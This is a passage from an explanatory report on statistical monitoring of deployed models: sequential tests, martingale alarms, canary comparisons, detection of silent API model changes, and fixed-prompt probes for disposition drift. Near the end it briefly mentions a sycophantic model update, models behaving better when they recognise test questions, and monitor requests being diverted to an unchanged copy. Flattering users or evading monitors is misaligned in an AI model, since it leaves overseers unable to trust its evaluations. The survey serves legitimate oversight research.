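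The three reviewers stopped using the alerts and went back to looking through charts by hand, guided partly by the news. They recorded one or two events per session and tended to miss those in smaller regions. On a quiet day, they couldn't tell whether nothing was happening or the thresholds were wrong.

The group replaced the alerts with a ranking. An algorithm scores every data point by how far it departs from its expected value, and reviewers work down the list until the remaining items no longer seem worth reviewing. They can see neighbouring regions on the same chart, filter out sources that are no longer maintained, and record whether an event is an outbreak or a data problem. Human review is useful because the explanation is often missing from the data. For example, a sharp rise in hospital admissions may come from a new rule about how hospitals record them. A reviewer can look up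 the rule, but an algorithm might take days to adapt to it. The group also changes the algorithm's inputs about once a month as the data sources change.

Over three months, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as when they browsed charts by hand, which they had started doing after the alerts failed. The paper's abstract, however, describes this as an improvement over "traditional alert-based methods". The full system was also faster than a bare list from the same kind of ranking algorithm, by a factor of five according to the results and six according to the conclusion. This suggests that much of the gain came from the ranking and the rest from the interface. But the group introduced its changes one after another with the same few people, so practice may account for some of the gain.

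Speed is only part of what a monitor needs. Joshi and colleagues report that reviewers corrected none of their records during the trial, compared with at least three corrections over a similar period with the bare list. But the researchers had no independent list of events, so they couldn't calculate how many the reviewers missed. A ranking also has an item at the top every day, even when nothing is wrong, so reviewers have to decide when to stop reading. That decision acts as an alert threshold, which varies with the reviewer's patience. Adding artificial faults to the streams, as the outbreak simulations do, would show how far down the list reviewers need to read to find them.

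## Sequential tests that tolerate harmless shifts

An adjusted baseline can show that an indicator has moved unexpectedly, but someone still has to check whether the change is harmful. Machine-learning researchers have built tests that take harm into account from the start. Most of these tests track a model's errors one case at a time, so they need labels. Researchers designed them mainly for models that predict something that can be checked, such as a diagnosis or a price.

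### Testing inputs and testing performance

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out two kinds of two-sample test for medical prediction models. Both compare cases from before the model's release with cases from afterwards.

- A *data-shift test* starts from the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution, and raises an alert when the data contradict it.
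- A *performance test* starts from the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which the hospital chooses in advance.

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% is no reason for an alert, however many cases confirm it. The data-shift test has no such tolerance, so on a large service it raises alerts over trivial changes. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day, and the emotional share goes from 10% one day to 10.5% the next. The gap is 3.7 times what chance typically produces, so the test raises an alert. But if the classifier still flags 2% of emotional conversations and 0.2% of the rest, the flagged share has risen only from 0.38% to 0.389%.

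In this scheme, a hospital looks for a data shift first and tests performance only if it finds one. This saves labels, because a test of the inputs alone needs none. But the screening is safe only if it also covers concept shift, and testing for that requires labels. The concept-shift test compares the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and assumes that the inputs haven't changed. If a hospital starts to admit older patients, the test can raise an alert even if the relation between age and illness hasn't changed. The covariate-shift test assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, an assumption that Dolin and colleagues concede is usually impossible to verify.

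An average error rate can also stay the same while errors rise for a minority. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients, and a change then lowers its error rate to 5% for adults but raises it to 30% for children, who make up a fifth of patients. The average is still 10%. Dolin and colleagues propose comparing the joint distribution of patients' characteristics and a marker for whether each prediction was correct, which would reveal the change. But this comparison would also detect a difference when only the mix of patients changes.

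### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

These tests compare two fixed samples, but a monitoring team looks at new data every day. If nothing changes, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alert each time the team runs it. If the team runs it daily on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alert within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. At the 1% level, the chance is 97% within a year. Testing all the data so far, instead of only the newest, slows this increase because successive tests share most of their data. Ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level still have about a 19% chance of a false alert, and the chance keeps rising with more tests.

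Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use random series of zeros and ones, 60% of them ones, to demonstrate the problem. They calculated a standard lower bound on the average, which should be too high only 10% of the time. The bound met this target when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they checked it after every new observation, the share of series with at least one error soon passed 10%.

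One remedy is to divide the 10% among the checks, but later checks then need very strong evidence to raise an alert. If the first check gets half of the 10%, the second a quarter and so on, the tenth gets about 0.01%. If the shares are instead proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the tenth gets about 0.06%. Both divisions produced looser bounds than a method based on betting.

### A bettor's capital

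A *test martingale* measures evidence of change as the capital of someone who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and the bettor's capital shouldn't grow on average. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for monitoring a prediction model, adapted from work by the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and others.

1. The operator keeps a calibration set of labelled cases from a time when the model worked.
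2. When the label for a new case arrives, the operator calculates the model's error and its *p-value*, roughly the share of cases with an error at least as large. A small p-value means an unusually large error.
3. Before seeing each p-value, the bettor chooses a bet. Her capital is then multiplied by 1 + ε(*p* − 0.5), where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet.
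4. The operator raises an alert when her capital reaches a set multiple of the original stake.

A bettor starts with £1 and always bets on small p-values, so each case multiplies her capital by 1.5 − *p*.

| Case | p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | £1.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | £1.26 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | £1.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.30 | £2.38 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.48 | £3.52 |

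If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the average multiplier is exactly 1. Suppose 1,000 such bettors each start with £1 and stop on reaching £100. Their bets are fair, so together they still hold £1,000 on average. Nobody can fall into debt, so on average at most 10 of them can have reached £100. The probability of *ever* reaching 100 times the stake is therefore at most 1%, however often the team looks. In general, the probability of ever reaching *c* times the stake is at most 1/*c*, which is known as Ville's inequality.

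Each bet in this scheme can multiply the capital by at most 1.5, so the capital needs at least 12 cases to reach the £100 that triggers an alert. If a fault made the errors so large that all p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the capital would typically grow by 24% per case and reach £100 after about 21 cases.

If nothing changes, the bets are fair and average capital stays at £1, but only because a few bettors get lucky. A typical bettor using this strategy loses about 4.4% of her capital per case. After 200 such cases she has about a hundredth of a penny left, and she would then need about 63 cases to detect the same fault instead of 21. Prinster and colleagues therefore spread the capital over all three bets, one of which is not to bet, and move it between them as p-values arrive.

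A 1% limit on the chance of a false alarm over a monitor's whole life may also be stricter than an operator needs. The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* in effect adds a new bettor with £1 at every case, and raises an alert when all the bettors together hold *c* pounds. Bettors added recently have not lost money during earlier quiet months. The procedure guarantees only an average of at least *c* cases before a false alarm, which is weaker than the 1% limit. With *c* = 20,000 and 200 labelled cases a day, that average is at least 100 days.

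Both procedures detect any change in the data stream, including harmless changes. Their p-values are valid only if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A service with different users at weekends breaks this condition every weekend. Dolin and colleagues object that hospital data break it constantly, because patients differ between sites and seasons, and because treatment affects later data.

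### Alerting only above a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that the distinction that matters for an alert is between harmful and harmless shifts, whatever their type. Their test uses two bounds on the model's error rate. One is an upper bound on the rate before release, from a labelled sample. The other is a lower bound on the rate since release, which the operator updates as labels arrive and which remains valid at every update. An alert goes out when

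**lower bound on current error > upper bound on original error + tolerance**

The operator sets the probability of ever raising a false alarm, such as 5%, and divides it between the two bounds. The method needs independent cases and a measure of loss with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It also needs labels for some cases, though these can arrive late or in batches. If the labels come only from people who complained, the bounds describe only those people's cases rather than the service as a whole.

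In the main simulation, the model sorts cases into two overlapping classes and is the best possible model when 25% of cases belong to class 1. Its error rate with that mix is 12.7%, according to Podkopaev and Ramdas's formula. The rate falls to 8.7% if class 1 shrinks to 10% of cases, and rises to 26% if class 1 grows to 75%. They tolerate a rise of 5 percentage points in the error rate, so growth in class 1 counts as harmless until the class makes up about 44% of cases.

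In practice the test needs a larger change than that. With 1,000 labelled cases from before release, the upper bound lies about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. The lower bound on current error therefore has to exceed roughly 20.2% to raise an alarm, although the operator defines harm as starting at 17.7%. If the true rate settles at 19%, the test will usually raise no alarm, however long it runs. A larger sample from before release would narrow this gap, as would bounds that tighten when the losses vary little. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested 20 mixes of the two classes, with 250 runs per mix and up to 2,000 cases per run. The tighter bounds detected harmful mixes more often and after fewer cases.

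They also tested networks that recognise images. One was trained on clean handwritten digits, then given digits that were blurred, shifted to one side or scribbled over with a zigzag. The tolerance was a 10-point rise in errors. Only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a human eye, so judging the images by how strange they looked would have flagged the wrong digits. In a second test, which used photographs of objects in artificial fog, only the thickest of three levels consistently pushed the failure rate beyond the tolerance.

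When the data may keep drifting, the test uses the average error since release, so a long good record delays the alert. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for 100 days, and then a fault raises it to 30%. Even with perfect measurement, the average since release doesn't pass 17.5% until 60 days later. Starting a new test at each case and responding to the first test that raises an alert removes most of this delay, but the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of cases. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is shorter when the shift raises the expected loss more.

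The model in the main simulation never changed, and every harmful shift came from a different mix of cases. Such an alert can therefore reflect real harm to users even when no update has broken the model, just as a flag rate can rise because the usage mix changed. To find a fault in the system itself, an operator would have to apply the test within each group of users, or to errors reweighted to a fixed mix.

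### Reweighting before raising an alarm

WATCH builds the reweighting into the martingale test. It runs two martingales at once. The first tests only the inputs and needs no labels. The second tests the model's errors and raises the alarms. When the first martingale passes a threshold, WATCH starts training a small classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It uses the classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and gives the matching calibration cases more weight.

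Suppose the calibration set has 90 easy cases with small errors and 10 hard cases with large ones. A new hard case has a larger error than five of the old hard cases. Only 5 of the 100 old errors exceed it, so its p-value is about 0.05. But if hard cases now make up half of all cases, each old hard case should count five times as much. The p-value is then about 0.25, which is unremarkable. If the calibration set contained no hard cases, no weights could correct for their arrival, and the second bettor's capital would grow.

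The two bettors together give a rough diagnosis.

| Bettor on inputs | Bettor on errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Loses or breaks even | Loses or breaks even | No change |
| Gains | Loses or breaks even | Covariate shift that reweighting can handle |
| Gains | Gains | Covariate shift too severe to handle |
| Loses or breaks even | Gains | Concept shift |

The third diagnosis is unreliable when several changes happen at once. If a news story brings in new users in the same week that the correct answers change, both bettors gain, and the rule attributes their gains to the new users.

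Prinster and colleagues tested the method with neural networks on real datasets, to which they added artificial shifts. In a survey of American medical spending, they changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The shift was harmless, because the model's prediction ranges still contained the truth at least 90% of the time, as intended. On average over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and the reweighted one did not. In a trial of only five runs on photographs with altered brightness, WATCH did not respond to a slight change, responded to a moderate one without reaching the threshold, and raised an alarm at a severe one.

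To measure detection delay, they introduced concept shifts and compared WATCH with the ordinary martingale and with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test at zero tolerance. Each method was set to have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The table gives the average number of cases between the shift and the alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with reweighted predictions |
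|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The martingales were three to five times as fast at detection, and reweighting barely slowed them. This advantage mostly disappeared under the looser guarantee of 20,000 cases on average before a false alarm. The Shiryaev–Roberts version of WATCH took 102, 156 and 143 cases, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's matching procedure took 111, 154 and 193. WATCH still needed less computing time, under a second per run compared with more than a minute for the matching procedure.

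The methods also detect different things. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test checks for a rise in one kind of failure, but a martingale can grow after any lasting change in the errors, including an improvement. WATCH counts it as a violation when prediction ranges contain the true value too often, because such ranges are wider than necessary. It has no setting for how much extra error is acceptable, so even a tiny concept shift will raise an alarm given enough data. An operator who wants to ignore a 2-point rise in errors needs Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, although it is slower.

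The 1% limit is less firm for WATCH than for a simple martingale. The first four versions of the paper omitted a condition that the proof requires: a new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the gap with help from the AI model Claude Opus 5. They then constructed a three-case counterexample in which a bettor gains 8.3% on average from a bet that should be fair. The covariate shifts that WATCH tests for satisfy the condition, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

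The software also departs from the theory by comparing all new cases with the same calibration set to save time, so the p-values are not independent of one another. The limit then holds exactly only if the calibration set matches the original data perfectly, which a large set does approximately. The estimated weights also have to be accurate. In one synthetic example, WATCH raised an alarm over a shift when it used a simple classifier that couldn't separate the old inputs from the new, but tolerated the same shift with a better classifier. Formally this isn't a false alarm, because the hypothesis under test includes the accuracy of the weights, though an operator may still consider it one.

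### Attributing a fall in performance

After an alert, staff need to know whether the cause lies in the users or in the answers. If the same groups appear before and after, the change can be split into a part due to the mix of groups and a part due to rates within them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles groups that appear in only one period. It adds an intermediate distribution of the kinds of case that both periods share, and divides the change in error into three steps.

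1. Move from the old mix to the shared cases, keeping the old error rates.
2. Stay with the shared cases and switch from the old error rates to the new ones.
3. Move from the shared cases to the new mix, keeping the new error rates.

Suppose a service's users were half students and half office workers, and are now half office workers and half pensioners. The error rate was 4% for students and 10% for office workers, an average of 7%. It is now 14% for office workers and 30% for pensioners, an average of 22%. Removing the students raises the average by 3 points, from 7% to 10%. The increase among office workers adds 4 points, taking it to 14%, and including the pensioners adds another 8, taking it to 22%. Only the 4-point increase compares the same group before and after. We cannot tell whether pensioners would have had a lower error rate before, because the service had no pensioners then.

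The middle step corresponds to concept shift as long as the model stays the same. If a company quietly updates its model, the error rate for office workers can rise even though the correct answers to their questions haven't changed, and the arithmetic would be identical. WATCH has the same limitation. An operator can check whether the update caused the rise by running the old model on the new questions, but outsiders usually can't.

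Other methods look for the variables or groups behind a change. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) attributes the change to inputs or to the relation between inputs and outcomes by reweighting one dataset to resemble the other. In a simulation with 10,000 cases from each period, its results matched the theoretical values. The method relies on a diagram of which variables cause which. The paper also tests a deliberately wrong diagram, in which outcomes cause inputs. With this diagram, the analyst divides the same data into different parts, so a change confined to one part of the true process can appear in several.

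*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether any subgroup has suffered a large fall in performance. It then tests whether a shift in a few named variables can explain the fall in every subgroup to within a tolerance. An explanation that the test does not reject counts as potentially important. But with little data the test can reject almost no explanations, so a long list of them may only mean that the sample was small.

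In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) focus on concept shift in tabular data. They search for a small set of variables that explains how the relation between inputs and outcome changed. They report that their method identified the right variables much more accurately than the baseline methods and needed few cases from the new period.

Lenders face a similar question when a credit score stops separating good borrowers from bad ones. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a fixed order of checks: test whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attribute whatever remains to the model. This helps lenders avoid replacing a sound model unnecessarily. But the remainder also includes any errors from the earlier steps, so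 the effect of a change in borrowers that the lender never recorded would be attributed to the model.

### When alerts alter the outcomes

All these tests assume the label accurately records whether the model was right, but in a hospital the model's own alerts can change the label. Suppose 100 patients each have a 50% chance of sepsis without extra treatment. The model raises an alert for all of them, doctors treat them, and 20 develop sepsis instead of 50. In the records, the model appears to have overestimated the risk, even though its alerts prevented 30 cases. If engineers retrained it on those records, it would learn to rate such patients as fairly safe.

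Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examine whether a hospital can avoid this by monitoring only patients who received no extra treatment. An overall error rate for these patients is misleading because doctors selectively treat high-risk patients. The researchers therefore compare outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk, and show that this works under either of two assumptions.

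One assumption is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to whether they would fall ill without treatment. This would hold if doctors went only by the score. The other assumption allows doctors to use information that the model lacks, provided the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose the predicted risk is 30%, but doctors treat the patients who look worst, so only 20% of those left untreated fall ill. If the true risk for the whole group rises to 38% and the bias remains 10 points, the untreated rate rises to 28%, and the monitor picks up the full increase of 8 points. If doctors sense that something is wrong and treat more of the patients who look ill, the untreated rate may stay at 20%, and the monitor would miss the increase.

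Feng and colleagues charted a running total of evidence for change (a CUSUM), with an alert threshold that they recalculated as patients arrived. They aimed for a 10% chance of a false alarm over the monitoring period. In simulations with a fixed model, the false-alarm rate was higher than this when the baseline sample was small, and approached 10% as the sample grew. For models that retrain continually, the rate ranged from about 10% to 24%, depending on the type of model and how the chart measured a shift. Some of those alarms reflected small but real calibration errors that retraining had introduced.

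Doctors' trust in the model affected the delay. In one simulation, doctors treated almost every patient with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, alerts came much later than when doctors ignored the score, because few such patients remained untreated. When it deteriorated for low-risk and high-risk patients alike, trust made little difference. In the worst case for the second assumption, doctors changed how they chose patients at the moment the model deteriorated, and the share of runs with an alert dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues mention one remedy, withholding the model's recommendation from randomly chosen patients where that is ethical.

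They also applied the chart to 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. A model trained on patients up to May 2019 predicted nausea or vomiting after surgery, and monitoring began in mid-December 2019 with a 20% false-alarm probability. The chart started to rise in May 2020, during the pandemic, and the alarm came late that year. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different patients were having surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The chart can't separate these causes. The analysis was also retrospective, so the model's alerts had no influence on treatment. It therefore doesn't test the method when alerts change treatment, which is the problem that motivated it.

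A version of the model that retrained after every 10 patients triggered no alarm, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Only 60% of patients were available for monitoring, so collecting the first 200 took from July 2019 until October 2020. The baseline therefore included the months when the first chart had begun to rise.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) concludes that monitoring has to target a causal quantity when a system affects its own outcomes. For the hospital, that means estimating what would have happened without the alert. A chatbot operator has the same problem if it passes flagged conversations to a more cautious model, because fewer of them then end badly and the classifier appears to flag too many.

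### Working with few labels or none

Unlabelled inputs can't in general reveal concept shift, as Solozobov's fraud experiment showed, and WATCH's first bettor has the same limitation. Detecting concept shift requires a label or outside knowledge, such as a list of new laws.

Operators can estimate missing labels, but estimates learned from old data may be wrong after the kind of change they are trying to detect. *Prediction-powered* methods combine many estimated labels with a few true ones, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to monitoring. Suppose an automatic grader marks 6% of 100,000 answers as bad. Reviewers check a random 500 of them and find that 8% are bad, while the grader marked 6% of the same 500 as bad. Adding the 2-point difference to the grader's overall rate gives a corrected estimate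 of 8%. The correction has to come from recent cases because the grader's mistakes can change too.

These tests are harder to apply to language models. Dolin and colleagues exclude them. The difficulties that their framework doesn't yet cover include changing prompts, variable answers, invented facts, and feedback loops between a model and the systems that use its output. Prinster and colleagues leave large general-purpose models and AI agents to future work. The mathematics would allow an operator to apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to a chatbot, with reviewers marking each sampled conversation as harmful or not, but the number of conversations they would have to read is an obstacle.

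A bettor who knew in advance that a fault would double the harm rate could choose the best possible bets. The table shows roughly how many labelled conversations she would still need to turn £1 into £100.

| Harm rate before → after | Labelled conversations needed | Days at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 104 | 1 |
| 1% → 2% | 1,200 | 6 |
| 0.01% → 0.02% | 119,000 | 596 |

For common failures such as wrong answers to factual questions, these tests are practical with a small team of reviewers. For harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the operator has to review suspicious conversations more often than ordinary ones and correct for the uneven sampling. The operator then depends on the classifier again to find suspicious conversations, and it tends to miss kinds of harm it wasn't trained to recognise.

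## Controlled comparisons inside a running service

Adjusted baselines and sequential tests compare the present with the past, so they depend on an estimate of how users would have behaved without a fault. Operators can sometimes avoid this estimate by running two versions of a system at the same time, or by asking the system the same questions every day. They can also have people read a random sample of conversations, which measures harm directly no matter how much usage has changed.

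### Old and new versions side by side

Software companies often try out an update with a *canary test*. The company randomly assigns users to the current software or the new version, and blocks the new version if it performs significantly worse, as *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) explains. Because the assignment is random, the two groups have nearly the same mix of users, and a news story reaches both. Unlike with difference-in-differences, the operator doesn't have to find a rival whose complaints follow the same trend as its own.

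Suppose each group has 100,000 users and normally sends 400 complaints a week. One group gets the new version in the same week that newspapers report a chatbot scandal, and the scandal raises complaints by half.

| Week | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week, no fault | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| News story, no fault | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| News story, fault in the new version | 600 | 720 | 120 |
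| News story, fault in both groups | 720 | 720 | 0 |

A fixed threshold of 460, three standard deviations above 400, would raise an alert in all three news weeks. The difference between the groups stands out only when the new version has a fault. It is then 120 complaints, more than three times the difference of about 36 (√(600 + 720)) that chance typically produces. The ratio of 1.2 describes the fault better than the difference does, because the same fault would add only 80 complaints in an ordinary week.

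In the last row, the fault affects both groups, so the comparison shows no difference between them. This can happen if the fault is in shared servers or a shared safety filter, or if the old version already had it. All three faults that Anthropic traced in 2025 were in its infrastructure, so a comparison of two models on the same machines might have missed them.

Random assignment also can't correct for an update that changes how people complain, such as one that hides the report button. A well-run comparison still misleads if it measures the wrong outcome, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update that users liked in A/B tests.

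A small test group protects users from a bad update but makes the fault harder to see. With 1,000 users in each group, the operator would expect about four complaints a week, and a fault that raised complaints by 20% would add less than one.

Netflix uses canary tests to catch faults such as a longer wait between pressing play and the start of a film. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, argue against comparing only average waits, because an update could leave the average unchanged while more people wait a very long time. They instead compare the whole distribution of waits, using a sequential test that limits false alarms no matter how often engineers check the results. Netflix's earlier tool used tests designed to be run once, but developers ran them repeatedly.

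Comparing whole distributions takes a lot of data. Under the simplest, single-look formula from Lindon and colleagues, with 10,000 devices in each group and a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of devices that wait longer than some limit must differ by about 3 percentage points for the test to detect it, so an increase from 1% to 3% would be missed.

An operator can run a test with fewer users if it adjusts for data on each user from before the test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) gives a streaming example in which delays on the same device before and after the start of the test had a correlation of about 0.7. Adjusting for the earlier delays removes about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49), so the test needs only about half as many devices. The reduction would be smaller for rare harms, because most people who have a harmful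 conversation in one week had none the week before.

### Users who adapt

The two groups start out alike, but using different versions can change how they behave. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a novelty effect, in which people's interest in something new fades, and a primacy effect, in which their response grows over time. A one-week test of a new voice feature will overstate its lasting effect on the flag rate if the feature attracts lonely users for only a fortnight, and understate it if users slowly come to depend on the feature.

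The effect of users adapting to a model can be large. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to different versions of the image generator DALL-E without telling them which they had. The 1,893 participants in the analysis each made at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture. Those with DALL-E 3 got closer than those with DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people changing their prompts to suit the better model.

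A comparison of random groups includes the effect of any change in user behaviour that the new version causes. This makes it the right measure for deciding whether to release the version, since harm matters whether it comes from the model or from what people now ask of it. An engineer looking for a bug needs to separate the model's effect from the change in user behaviour, and can do so by running stored prompts from one group through both versions. The DALL-E sessions lasted at most 25 minutes and offered a bonus for good results, so they provide little evidence of how people adapt to a chatbot over months.

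### Fixed prompts and the dispute over GPT-4

Sending a system the same prompts at regular intervals removes user behaviour from the comparison. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same prompts. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow an instruction to reason step by step.

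*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, points out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Many readers had taken the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

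Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to their test, and the figures above come from this revised version. The June model classified about 99% of the numbers as composite, so its score of 51% was hardly better than guessing. But the March score of 84% isn't strong evidence of mathematical ability either. About 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A model that labelled those composite and every other number prime would also score about 84%. The critics had left out composites with small factors, so this shortcut wouldn't have worked on their test.

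The measure for code had a different problem. It tested whether the model's whole answer would run as a program, and GPT-4 had begun to add text around its code. The researchers counted these answers as failures without checking whether the code itself was correct.

The critique distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour and concludes that only the behaviour had clearly changed. A change in behaviour can still cause an incident for someone whose software depends on the model, because a program that expects pure code will fail when it receives an explanation as well. The fixed prompts detected a real change, but the scores were misleading about what had changed.

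### Silent changes behind an interface

OpenAI had labelled the March and June models as different versions. Outsiders also want to know when a company changes a model without renaming it. They usually reach the model through an API, an interface for other software. Each combination of model and provider is called an endpoint.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of answers from an endpoint with a reference sample, either from a trusted copy of the model or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and calculate:

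**distance = average matches within the reference + average matches within the endpoint − 2 × average matches between them**

If two reference answers typically match in 12 positions, two endpoint answers also match in 12, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match in 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The researchers then shuffle the answers between the samples many times to see how often chance produces a distance that large.

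With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included watermarks and *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per endpoint.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results. On smaller models, the power to detect quantisation stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate expected from chance alone. Copies of the same model could also look quite different because providers run them on different software. Some of the 11 flagged endpoints may therefore have had harmless differences, though Gao and colleagues found that some were further from Meta's original than a completely different model would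 have been.

Collecting whole answers every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares their average logarithms over many requests. The researchers tested it on 290 slightly altered copies of five models. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

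| Method | What it compares | Detection score | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Accuracy | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Whole answers | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The advantage over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the saving is not. The researchers could afford to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Two providers said they couldn't share details and two others didn't answer, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the alerts were correct.

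The alert rule compared one day of hourly readings with the day before. It triggered an alert only if the gap was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and at least 1.0 on the logarithmic scale. A gap of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rule would miss smaller changes, and could miss a large one that a provider introduced over several weeks.

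Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability.

1. Send many very short prompts three times each, at the setting that makes the model choose its likeliest token.
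2. Keep up to five prompts that got more than one answer.
3. Send each of these 50 times to record the normal mix of answers.
4. Send each three times a day and compare the answers with that mix.

Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie between two equally likely answers, so that the model gives the same one every time. If the model is unchanged, three answers to one prompt all agree a quarter of the time, and the chance of this happening with all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

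Using this method, the researchers found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the endpoints and alert rules were different.

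These tests detect any change to the model, whether it makes the model safer or more dangerous, so an alert is only a reason to run a fuller evaluation. They are also poor at detecting intermittent faults. Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a monitor that sent one typical request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. A provider could also recognise the monitor's requests and send them to an unchanged copy of the model.

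### Fixed prompts for harmful behaviour

Testing whether a change is harmful requires prompts that give the model a chance to misbehave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses three sets of questions to test whether a model seeks resources for itself, accepts being shut down and refuses harmful requests. Another AI model classifies the answers. Two of the sets have 30 questions each, and every question is written in six wordings. Answers to different wordings of the same question tend to be similar, so Kaplan counts each set as 30 independent questions rather than 180.

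Kaplan first ran a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, so the test shows how large a difference must be to indicate a real change. Kaplan notes that a later edition of the GPT-4 study included a similar comparison, in which the same version of a model gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions.

Kaplan then trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The questions could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. But in a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change even though two of the behaviours clearly did. An operator that monitors only the average across all its safety prompts could miss the same kind of change.

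One of the models could reason before it answered. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful, and got noticeably worse only at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company that tests a model with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money could therefore release a fault that its tests missed. Models may also recognise test questions and behave better on them. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected the results but couldn't rule it out.

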